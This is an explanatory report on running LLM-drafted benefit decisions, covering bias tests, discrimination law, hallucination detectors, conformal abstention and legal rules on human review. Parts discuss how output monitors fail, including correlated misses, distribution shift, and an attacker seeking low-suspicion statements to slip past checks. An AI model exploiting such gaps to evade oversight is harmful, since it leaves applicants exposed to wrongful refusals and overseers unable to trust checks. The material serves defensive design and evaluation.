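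Better engineering cannot remove the conflict entirely. The share of approved applicants who are eligible is *bt*/(*bt* + (1−*b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of all applicants who are eligible, *t* is the share of eligible applicants approved and *f* is the share of ineligible applicants approved. This is the same formula as for a guard's precision. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the share of approved applicants who are eligible must differ too, unless the system never approves an ineligible applicant. Even a system that made no mistakes would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, a ratio of 0.67. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse eligible people in group A or approve ineligible people in group B.

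Because the law entitles every eligible household to the benefit, the agency should prioritize equal approval rates across groups of eligible applicants. To establish who was eligible, experienced caseworkers have to re-decide a random sample of approved and refused cases without seeing the model's recommendation. Overall approval rates are easier to monitor, but they work better for flagging possible bias than as a target.

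In US law, using a more lenient threshold for the group with the lower approval rate risks being disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Since 1991, federal law has banned employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. It is safer to remove the cause of the lower rate for everyone. For example, if handwritten payslips produce errors, a caseworker can check all of them, whoever sent them.

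### Discrimination law in the United States

US law also recognises disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification. The harm need not be intentional, which makes the concept well suited to software. In 2026, however, several federal agencies stopped enforcing it:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
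- The Education Department now counts harmful school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* gives its argument that such cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race.
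- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has rolled back its fair-lending rules. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that a civil rights group has sued to overturn the change.

The four-fifths benchmark may also be withdrawn. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, which appear to be the 1978 document, according to the description in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio and the *z* test would work just as well without the guidelines, but they need demographic data. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the commission voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the yearly reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by race and sex.

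Private lawsuits continue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and a federal agency cannot repeal a statute. The most important AI case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which job applicants filed in 2023 against a hiring software company. They allege its tools discriminate against Black people, women, people over 40 and disabled people. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling that let most of the claims proceed, including one that the software uses gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", but an employment gap can look like a job qualification and still reveal an illness.

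No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. On 10 November the company asked the judge to reject the proposed class action and break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer configures the tools differently. If the configurations do differ, a supplier's general bias test cannot show that a particular customer's system is unbiased. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

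New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must publish selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, along with the ratios between those rates, but the law sets no ratio at which they must stop using a tool. The outcome test is therefore compulsory but not a hard guardrail. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. Mills adds that Connecticut has gone further in one respect by barring employers, since October 2026, from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

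### Using sensitive data to test for bias in the EU

Testing outcomes by ethnicity requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. The July amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which allows organisations to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. For providers of high-risk systems, the processing must be strictly necessary. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that providers must also meet every one of the article's safeguards. According to Cuatrecasas, these include limits on re-using the data, state-of-the-art security and deletion once the provider has corrected the bias. Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems.

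Providers must also show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. This is a reason to start with counterfactual tests, which can use invented names and don't require anyone's real ethnicity. But invented names cannot show whether the model misreads real applicants' payslips more often for one group than for another, so an agency has a specific reason to ask for the sensitive data. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing approval rates for men and women does not depend on Article 4a.

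## Stopping invented and unsupported statements

An LLM that treats every group alike can still draft a letter refusing someone because of a job she never had. Such errors have already appeared in courts, government reports and at least one immigration refusal.

### Documented cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions on filings in which generative AI invented citations or other material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases is falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 logged in the fourth by then. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he considers the total small. But the database covers only inventions that a court noticed and wrote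 about.

Invented cases can look plausible. In an appeal over a denied Social Security claim, a lawyer's brief cited three nonexistent cases with case numbers and the initials of real Arizona judges. Cronkite News (2025) reported that the judge found 12 of the brief's 19 cited cases "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

The consulting firm Deloitte made similar mistakes in a 2025 welfare report, for which the Australian government paid 440,000 Australian dollars. Newsday (2025) reported that it contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to nonexistent academic papers. A university researcher found the errors, and a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to check every reference. Deloitte refunded part of the fee. According to Fortune (2025), the firm admitted using an OpenAI model but maintained that its findings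 were unaffected.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada held the airline responsible and awarded $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been an LLM.

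The closest case to a benefit refusal comes from Canada's immigration department. In February 2026 it refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a biomedical researcher, because her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), the refusal letter described her job as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. A notice in the letter disclosed the use of generative AI and stated that an officer had verified the generated content. The department reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider.

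### Contradicted, unsupported or from the wrong file

A statement in a decision letter can fail in three ways:

- It contradicts the file. The tenancy agreement gives the rent as £140 a week, and the letter gives it as £104.
- The file does not support it. The letter mentions a warehouse job, and no document does. The applicant may really have such a job, but the agency has no evidence on which to refuse her.
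- It matches the wrong file. The letter accurately reports a landlord's statement about another tenant.

Adé's refusal may have resulted from a wrong-file error rather than invention. Moving2Canada (2026) notes that the refusal used a different occupation code from the one on her application. If someone or something attached the wrong code, the letter may have accurately described the wrong occupation. AI's role is also unclear. According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the department maintains that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application.

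Most research on hallucination leaves out errors caused by documents placed in the wrong file. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) count a sentence as a hallucination if it contradicts the source or if the source does not mention it. They assume that the source is accurate and relevant. If a clerk in a benefits office scans a letter into the wrong file, that assumption is false, and a detector that only compares the draft with the file will miss the error.

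### Checking one paragraph

Suppose the model writes this paragraph to the bakery worker, whose file has 14 pages:

> You earn £206.25 a week at Hill Street Bakery, and your employer says your hours will rise in July. You also earn £180 a week at Northgate Warehouse. Your rent is £104 a week. Your landlord's letter of 12 May confirms that you owe no rent. Your income of £386.25 a week is above the limit of £350, so we cannot pay you housing benefit.

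An LLM first splits the paragraph into claims, each of which is true or false on its own, and attaches the page that the drafting model cited for it. Five of the claims are about facts in the file:

| Claim | Cited record | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|
| She earns £206.25 a week at the bakery | Payslips, pages 4–6 | Supported: each payslip shows £412.50 for two weeks |
| Her employer says her hours will rise in July | Employer's letter, page 8 | Unsupported: the employer only hopes to offer more hours |
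| She earns £180 a week at the warehouse | Payslip, page 15 | Unsupported: the file has no page 15 |
| Her rent is £104 a week | Tenancy agreement, page 1 | Contradicted: the agreement gives £140 |
| Her landlord confirmed on 12 May that she owes no rent | Landlord's letter, page 11 | Wrong file: the letter is about another tenant |

Splitting the letter into claims can introduce new errors. If the LLM shortens the second claim to "Her hours will rise in July", the claim no longer shows that this is the employer's view. If the LLM leaves a claim out, that claim won't be checked. Ordinary software can catch some of these errors by confirming that every name, date and amount in the letter appears in at least one claim, and holding the draft if any are missing.

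Splitting a letter into claims also makes it easier to see why long letters fail so often. If a letter makes 20 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. By the same arithmetic, a check that wrongly flags 1% of good claims will hold about 18% of letters in which all 20 claims are good.

Software checks that each cited page exists, so a citation to page 15 of a 14-page file fails at once. Citations to law need the same check against an official list of statutes and cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this built by Free Law Project, a US organisation. Citing a source that doesn't exist can undermine a decision, whether a person or software wrote it. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports a Canadian judge's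 finding to that effect in the case of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016.

**Do the details match?** Software then compares names, dates and amounts with the cited page, which catches the £104 rent. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example. An amount earns 0.30 points if the same digits appear in the document, 0.40 if they appear next to the right label, such as "Total Due", and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. The correct total of €1,234.56 scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, it earns points only for format and size, and the score drops to 0.30.

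The extra weight on the label is justified because a number can be copied correctly but used to mean the wrong thing. A letter that gave the bakery worker's income as £412.50 a week would match the digits on her payslips but report twice her actual wages, so the agency's software must also read the pay period.

Software can tolerate small differences in names, so that "Hill St Bakery" matches "Hill Street Bakery", but it should never tolerate them in amounts. The correct and incorrect totals in the last example are both eight characters long and match in six positions, so a lenient comparison could accept the error.

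Software should check that every record is about the applicant by comparing its name, address and case number with the applicant's. For example, a landlord's letter can be real, have the right date and confirm that a tenant owes no rent, but give the wrong address. The software should send mismatched records to a caseworker rather than delete them, because a file may properly contain a partner's payslip or a document in the applicant's former name.

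**Does the passage support the claim?** The employer wrote that the bakery hopes to offer more hours from July, which does not entail the claim that hours will rise. A passage entails a claim only if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. An exact comparison misses this error because the name, topic and month all match. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates how likely a passage is to support a claim. An LLM judge can do the same when given both texts and a question.

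The agency should give the checker only the cited page, since detectors do worse on long texts. But another page may contradict the cited one. For example, if the landlord raised the rent in April, the original agreement will still support the old figure. A second check should search the rest of the file for mentions of the same fact, and the agency's rules should specify which record prevails.

### Checking the conclusion against the rules

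Even if every fact in a letter is right, the refusal may not follow from them. Without the warehouse wages, the bakery worker's income is £206.25, below the £350 limit, so there is no longer a reason to refuse her. Comparing the two numbers catches this, but benefit rules also have exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions.

A logic-based check stores the rules as formulas. A program called a solver then takes the facts and asks whether the rules allow a refusal, and whether they allow an approval:

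| Rules allow refusal | Rules allow approval | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The refusal follows from the facts | Pass the refusal to the next check |
| No | Yes | The refusal contradicts the rules | Block it |
| Yes | Yes | The facts do not settle the case | Ask for the missing fact |
| No | No | The facts or the rules contradict each other | Send the case to a specialist |

The third row is especially useful. Suppose the income limit is higher for households with a disabled member, and the file does not show whether anyone in the household is disabled. An LLM might refuse an applicant whose income is just above the ordinary limit, as if nobody in the household were disabled. The solver finds that both outcomes are possible, so the software can block the refusal and request the missing information from the applicant.

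The solver's answer is exact, but only for the facts and formulas it receives. If an LLM converts the letter into facts and misreads a date, the solver will apply the rules correctly to the wrong date. The agency can reduce this risk by taking facts from the structured record and checking them against the file first. Lawyers also have to check the formulas, which is a large task for rules as long as the French housing-benefit code. Some terms, such as a "reasonable" rent, have no formula and still need a caseworker's judgement.

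### Methods that need no source

Some methods look for signs of model uncertainty instead of comparing the answer with a document. They can help when no document is available, for example when a website assistant answers an unexpected question.

The simplest method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *HalluGuard* that software can average the similarity of all *K*(*K*−1)/2 pairs of *K* answers. A low average suggests that the model is guessing. But measuring similarity by shared words is misleading, because "She earns £206.25 a week" and "She earns £412.50 a week" share almost every word.

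Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how widely they spread. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over all groups. Suppose the model states the bakery worker's weekly income ten times. Six answers give £206.25, three give £412.50 and one gives £386.25. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 2.30 if all ten differed. The agency would hold any answer whose entropy is above a threshold.

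Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. If the model always reads two weeks' pay as one week's, all ten answers will be £412.50, the entropy will be 0, and the wrong wage will pass the check. Zeng and colleagues express a similar idea mathematically. They bound the error in an answer by the sum of two distances, one from the right answer to the model's average answer and the other from that average to the answer it gave. Repetition measures only how far answers scatter around the average, not whether the average is right.

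An agency's model can give the same wrong answer every time for many reasons. The model may have learned last year's income limit, the scanner may have turned a 1 into a 7, or the file may contain another tenant's letter.

Agreement checks can also raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, a well-known method that compares an answer with other answers to the same question. On one set of questions with source texts, the version that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 92% of the bad answers, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were bad.

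A probe that reads an LLM's internal activity can look for hallucinations as well as toxic language. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) built a probe into the model that writes the answer, so it scores each token as the model produces it. They also trained the model and probe together, and Llama 2 7B's hallucination rate on their test questions fell from 57% to 13%. Half of those questions had no answer in the supplied text, and the model learned to decline many more of them. The training is therefore a useful soft guardrail, and a hard guardrail could use the probe's score.

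Like comparing repeated answers, a probe can miss errors when the model is confidently wrong, because the model's internal activity may then look much as it does when it is right. Training probes with source text can help. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained some probes on answers with source text and others on answers without it. The probes trained with sources did far better on answers to which a source applied, although the two training sets also differed in other ways.

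### How well detectors find real errors

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 100% only if the detector catches every bad answer (100% recall) and raises no false alarms (100% precision). When the two rates differ, F1 is closer to the lower one. For example, a precision of 20% and a recall of 100% give an F1 of 33%, although their average is 60%.

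Chen and colleagues showed that a detector can look far better than it is when the bad answers in a benchmark were written to be wrong. They trained a detector, based on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, separately for each of three benchmarks. Its F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, where researchers had told an LLM to write wrong answers. Its F1 was 67.1% on RAGTruth's questions and 66.3% on TRIVIA+, their own benchmark. In both of these, models had made the mistakes while trying to answer correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge without special training, did slightly better on TRIVIA+, at 69.4%.

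An agency that tests its grounding check by asking an LLM to insert false wages into letters may therefore overestimate how well the check works. As with toxic drafts, the test set should include mistakes the agency's own model has made.

TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers from three models, with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. Between two and six people labelled each answer sentence by sentence, and an answer counted as bad if even one sentence was contradicted or unsupported. The task was hard for people too, and a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time. In the final labels, 35% of the answers were bad, but this rate doesn't reflect ordinary use because the researchers had picked questions that a strong model seemed to have answered badly.

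Every detector performed worse on sources of more than 5,000 characters than on sources of under 1,000. Five thousand characters is roughly two pages, and a tenancy agreement alone is often longer. The LLM judge's F1 fell least, from 0.71 to 0.62, and the trained detector's fell most, from 0.73 to 0.50.

A test score also depends on who labels the test answers. One LLM judge, given three examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 92.9% against another LLM's labels but 69.2% against the human labels. A supplier who reports a score above 90% should therefore state who decided which answers were bad.

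### Why the share of bad drafts matters

A detector's F1 also depends on how common bad answers are. Suppose a detector has a precision and a recall of 67% when 35% of drafts are bad. To produce those numbers, it must wrongly flag about 18% of good drafts. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision falls as bad drafts become rarer, as it did for toxic letters, and F1 falls with it:

| Out of 1,000 drafts | 350 bad | 100 bad | 20 bad |
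|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts caught | 235 | 67 | 13 |
| Good drafts wrongly flagged | 116 | 160 | 174 |
| Precision | 67% | 30% | 7% |
| F1 | 67% | 41% | 13% |

The column that applies depends on the model and the task. In RAGTruth, GPT-4 made unsupported statements in 9.3% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 55.8%, but both models date from 2023. Tripathi and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier on business queries, and the models hallucinated in 3% to 9% of answers. Law is harder, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article first published in 2024 that found rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that look up sources before answering.

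The leading models of late 2026 are probably better than all of these, and the fall in court cases is consistent with that. The agency could estimate its own rate by comparing 500 randomly chosen drafts with their files. If 10 of them contained an unsupported statement, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 4%. At that rate, only one in 14 flags from a detector like the one in the table would be correct.

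### Comparing checks on RAGTruth

RAGTruth can be used to compare quite different checks for unsupported statements. It contains nearly 18,000 answers that six models generated from source texts or from structured records, such as a list of a business's details. Human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicted or did not support. About 35% of the 2,700 answers in the test set contain at least one such passage.

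The table uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on where the agency sets its threshold.

| Check | AUROC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text and arithmetic | 0.64 | Răduță and colleagues |
| MiniCheck, an entailment model | 0.66 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
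| LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.85 | Răduță and colleagues |
| Grounding Probe | 0.88–0.89 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Grounding Probe with a detector of unsupported passages | 0.92 | Rathmayr and colleagues |

MiniCheck judged each answer as a whole here, so the result does not show how well it would do on single claims. A good LLM judge clearly beats word matching on free text, and two recent models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored almost the same as judges. Small, older models were much worse: the four that Rathmayr and colleagues asked directly scored between 0.42 and 0.73.

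The Grounding Probe, which the three researchers published in October 2026, uses the internal activity of the same small models instead of their verdicts. One of these models acts as an observer, separate from the model that wrote the answer, and reads the source, the question and the finished answer without writing anything. The probe averages the observer's internal activity over the answer's tokens, at a layer near the middle of the network, and converts the average into a probability that the answer is unsupported. This raised AUROC by at least 0.166 for each of the four models compared with asking them for a verdict.

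For an agency, the Grounding Probe's main advantage over earlier probes is that it never needs access to the model that wrote the letter. The same probe worked on answers from all six models in RAGTruth. When the researchers removed one model's answers from the training data, the loss on that model was at most about 0.02.

The results also confirm that detection is less accurate when errors are rarer. The best probe's F1 was 0.76 over the whole test set but about 0.40 on the two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their answers. Combining it with the other detector raised the lower score to between 0.56 and 0.58. Hallucinations were hardest to detect in summaries, which the housing agency's model writes first. The tests were all in English, and no source was nearly as long as a full housing file, so the agency would have to train and test a probe on its own documents.

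### "Zero hallucination, by construction"

In July 2026, Răduță and colleagues of the software company FlowX.AI published the boldest of these claims. They argue that a whole system can enforce "zero hallucination" even though no model can achieve it. Their design has six layers: approved sources, limits on what the model can do, checks against the source, abstention, a full record, and continuous monitoring.

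Containing errors outside the model is a sound idea, and it is what a hard guardrail does. However, the evidence falls well short of what the title claims. The researchers tested a simplified version of their source matching on RAGTruth, where it had 84.2% recall, 41.5% precision and an F1 of 55.6%. These figures imply that it missed about 150 of some 940 bad answers and wrongly flagged more than 1,100 of about 1,760 good ones. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 51.7%.

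Matching scored slightly lower on answers written from structured records than flagging every answer would have, although Răduță and colleagues argue that it is strong there, as it should be. About 64% of those answers were bad, so flagging all of them would have given an F1 of 78.3%, compared with the detector's 77.6%. The detector came close to flagging everything, marking about 840 of 900 answers as bad. Looking up a single wage on a payslip is a much narrower task and may well work better, but this test does not measure it.

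The LLM judge outperformed the matching score, as the table shows, and averaging the two scores did not improve on the judge alone. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment covered two of the six layers and did not use the company's actual product, and that some errors will always get through.

They argue that adding layers helps because the share of errors that escape all of them is the product of the shares that each one misses. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but often they are not. If the scanner reads £140 as £740, the matching software and the LLM judge both compare the letter with the same wrong text and approve it. In general, the share of errors that escapes two checks is the share that the first misses multiplied by the share of *those* errors that the second also misses. An agency can measure the latter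 share by collecting errors that got past the first check and running the second on them.

The phrase "by construction" does fit a narrower promise: the model cannot misstate an amount that software fills in from the payment record.

### Abstaining when the evidence is weak

When the checks leave a claim in doubt, the system can abstain and pass the case to a person. How much that helps depends on how well the suspicion score separates good drafts from bad ones. Răduță and colleagues simulated a system that withheld the most suspicious half of the RAGTruth answers. The share of good answers rose from 65% in the full set to 76% in the remaining half, so almost a quarter of the answers it still gave were bad.

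Calibrated abstention uses examples to set the threshold, and one version, called conformal prediction, comes with a mathematical guarantee. The agency collects 99 drafts that people have found to contain an unsupported statement and ranks them by suspicion score. It then holds every future draft that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of the 99. When the model writes another faulty draft, that draft's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The draft gets through only if it lands in one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5 in 100. More generally, a threshold at the *k*th-lowest score of *n* faulty drafts lets through a new one with a probability of at most *k*/(*n*+1).

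The guarantee does not depend on how the score works or whether it is any good. A random score would satisfy it by holding about 95% of good and bad drafts alike. The agency therefore has to measure separately how many good drafts it would hold.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new faulty draft comes from the same mix of cases as the 99. A new model, a redesigned payslip or a change in who applies can break that assumption without any warning from the software. An attacker who looks for statements with low scores can do the same. After each change, the agency needs a fresh set of faulty drafts before it can rely on the guarantee again.

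The limit is also an average across all faulty drafts. If a tenth of them come from handwritten files, the check could miss 40% of those and about 1% of the rest and still miss only 5% overall. An agency that wants the same protection for both kinds of file has to set a separate threshold for each, using enough examples of both.

Suppose that 5% of the agency's drafts state an unsupported income and that its rule allows at most 0.1% of released letters to do so. A miss rate of 5% would let through about 0.25% of all drafts, which is too many. Setting the threshold at the lowest of the 99 scores reduces the expected miss rate to at most 1%, or 0.05% of all drafts. The agency would then expect to meet its limit if the checks released at least half of the drafts.

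## Choosing which cases go to a human reviewer

A caseworker has to handle every draft that a check holds, and the agency has far more drafts than caseworkers can read. The agency can require human review before every decision, before every adverse decision, when a check flags a case, for a random sample of cases, or on appeal. The choice determines which errors reviewers can catch, who has to wait and how many staff the agency needs.

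### Where a person can enter

The table assumes that a review takes 12 minutes and that a quarter of the 2,000 daily drafts recommend refusal. It also assumes 25 appeals a day, each taking an hour because the reviewer has to read the applicant's arguments and any new evidence.

| Review point | Errors a reviewer can reach | Who waits | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before every decision | Any error in a draft | Every applicant | 2,000 | 400 |
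| Before every adverse decision | Wrongful refusals and cuts | Everyone facing a refusal or cut | 500 | 100 |
| On flagged cases | Errors that a check detected | Everyone with a flagged draft, including false alarms | 120 | 24 |
| On a random sample | Any error, but only in the few cases drawn | The sampled applicants, or nobody if the review follows release | 38 | 8 |
| On appeal | Errors that an applicant notices and contests | Applicants who appeal, often without the money meanwhile | 25 | 25 |

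Reviewing every decision would in theory cover the most errors, but the agency would need 67 reviewers, with six working hours each, to do it properly. Ten reviewers would have 1.8 minutes a case, which is hardly enough to read a tenancy agreement. They would sign every letter without having examined most of the files.

Reviewing adverse decisions focuses reviewers' time on cases where a mistake can make someone lose their home. The agency has to define "adverse" broadly, because an approval can still award too little. If a household is entitled to £140 a week but is awarded £90, the applicant may never realise that she is owed more. Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, a decision that "materially reduces" access to a service is an adverse outcome, as is an outright denial. The agency's software could likewise treat any award below the amount claimed as adverse. This would still miss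 wrongful approvals, which can also hurt a household if the agency later reclaims the money.

Appeals can expose errors the agency could not find, because the applicant knows things that are not in the file. But if 40 of the day's 500 refusals are wrong and a quarter of those 40 applicants appeal, the other 30 wrongful refusals stand.

The agency's first plan combines flagged cases with a random sample. The checks flag 120 drafts, and software draws 38 of the other 1,880, or about 2%. At 12 minutes each, the 158 reviews take about 32 hours and occupy six reviewers.

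That plan conflicts with the agency's rule that a caseworker must sign every refusal. If 60 of the flagged drafts and 9 of the sampled ones are refusals, caseworkers still have to read another 431 refusals. That adds 86 hours, for a total of about 118, which requires 20 reviewers. If the agency hires only six, it has to drop the rule or collect signatures from people who haven't read the files.

### The errors that remain

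Suppose 100 of the 2,000 drafts are wrong for any reason, including omissions and misapplied rules. The checks flag 70 of them, along with 50 good drafts. If reviewers see only the flagged drafts and correct 80% of the wrong ones, they fix 56, and 44 remain wrong. If they correct only half, they fix 35, and 65 remain wrong.

In general, *E*(1 − *dc*) errors remain, where *E* is the number of wrong drafts, *d* is the share of them that the checks flag, and *c* is the share of those flagged drafts that reviewers correct. Even if reviewers corrected every flagged error, 30 would remain, because reviewers never see the wrong drafts that the checks miss.

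Reviewers who see only the flagged cases also would not know that the 30 missed errors exist. If a model update doubled the missed errors to 60 and left the flagged cases unchanged, they would not notice. If a check broke and passed everything, the queue would get shorter, and a manager might conclude that the model had improved.

The agency can estimate how many errors go unflagged by reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases. Software has to draw the sample, since a manager who picks cases may avoid the thick files. With 30 errors among 1,880 unflagged drafts each day, a daily sample of 38 contains 0.6 errors on average, so reviewing it corrects very few of them. Over 20 working days, however, the agency reviews 760 sampled cases and can expect to find about 12 errors if reviewers notice them all. That is a rate of 1.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 2.7%, or between 17 and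 52 missed errors a day.

The agency can learn more from the same 38 reviews by sampling risky files more heavily. If 80 of the unflagged files contain handwritten payslips, software could draw 20 of those and 18 of the other 1,800. To estimate total errors, the agency would then count each error found in a handwritten file as 4 and each error found in another file as 100. Without these weights, it would overestimate its error rate if handwritten files had errors more often than the rest.

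These calculations assume that reviewers are as good at finding the errors the checks missed as the ones they flagged. Reviewers are often worse at finding the missed errors, because whatever caused the checks to miss them can also mislead a person. If the scanner misreads a payslip and the reviewer's screen shows the extracted text instead of the page, the reviewer sees the same wrong wage that the software used. If a summary omits a disability, the grounding check and a hurried reader can both miss the omission because it doesn't make any sentence in the summary false.

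Suppose reviewers correct 80% of flagged errors but only 30% of the others. If they reviewed all 2,000 cases, they would correct 56 flagged errors and 9 others, leaving 35 errors rather than the 20 the agency might expect if it assumed an 80% correction rate throughout. The agency would also underestimate how many errors go unflagged, because reviewers would notice only about 4 of the 12 in the sample, reducing the estimate from 30 a day to about 9. People who review the sample should therefore work from the original documents and decide each case before they see the draft, even if that takes longer than 12 minutes.

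### Who has a right to review

The law partly settles which cases the agency sends to a human reviewer. According to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, human review can determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and it can also be a legal duty in itself.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice called the article a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

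In this case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to disclose the weight of each factor, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If the score had counted only as preparation for a decision, the woman would also have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain.

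An applicant could make the same argument about an LLM's recommendation. If caseworkers nearly always refuse when the LLM recommends refusal, the recommendation may count as the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter. The argument is strongest when an outside supplier runs the model, because the supplier then holds the explanation while the agency sends the refusal, much as in the SCHUFA case. The court set no percentage for "strongly", but the experiment with 200 closed files would give the agency some evidence either way.

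Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision rests even partly on health or other specially protected data, as it may when a housing applicant is disabled. The organisation then needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that provides for the decision.

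Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a test for this in March. According to the draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
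- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

The test for human involvement applies to each decision separately. The ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Entering data doesn't count as involvement either, so a clerk who types in an applicant's wages has not taken part in the decision.

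Under the six-reviewer plan, at most 158 of the day's decisions could pass this test, and the other 1,842 would be solely automated. If reviewers read the sample after the letters have gone out, only the 120 flagged cases could pass, because the ICO requires human involvement before the decision applies to the person. Approvals count as well as refusals, since the guidance treats both as having a legal effect and gives housing support as an example. The agency can therefore use a random sample to estimate its error rate, but sampling does not change the legal status of the cases outside the sample.

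The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, requires human review after a decision whenever a person asks for it, and calls this human intervention. The reviewer should have all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the applicant. The organisation has one month to act on the request and can take two more if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. The ICO also advises organisations to track the results, because frequent reversals may mean that the system is faulty. Rare reversals are weaker evidence that it works, because they don't include decisions that nobody challenged.

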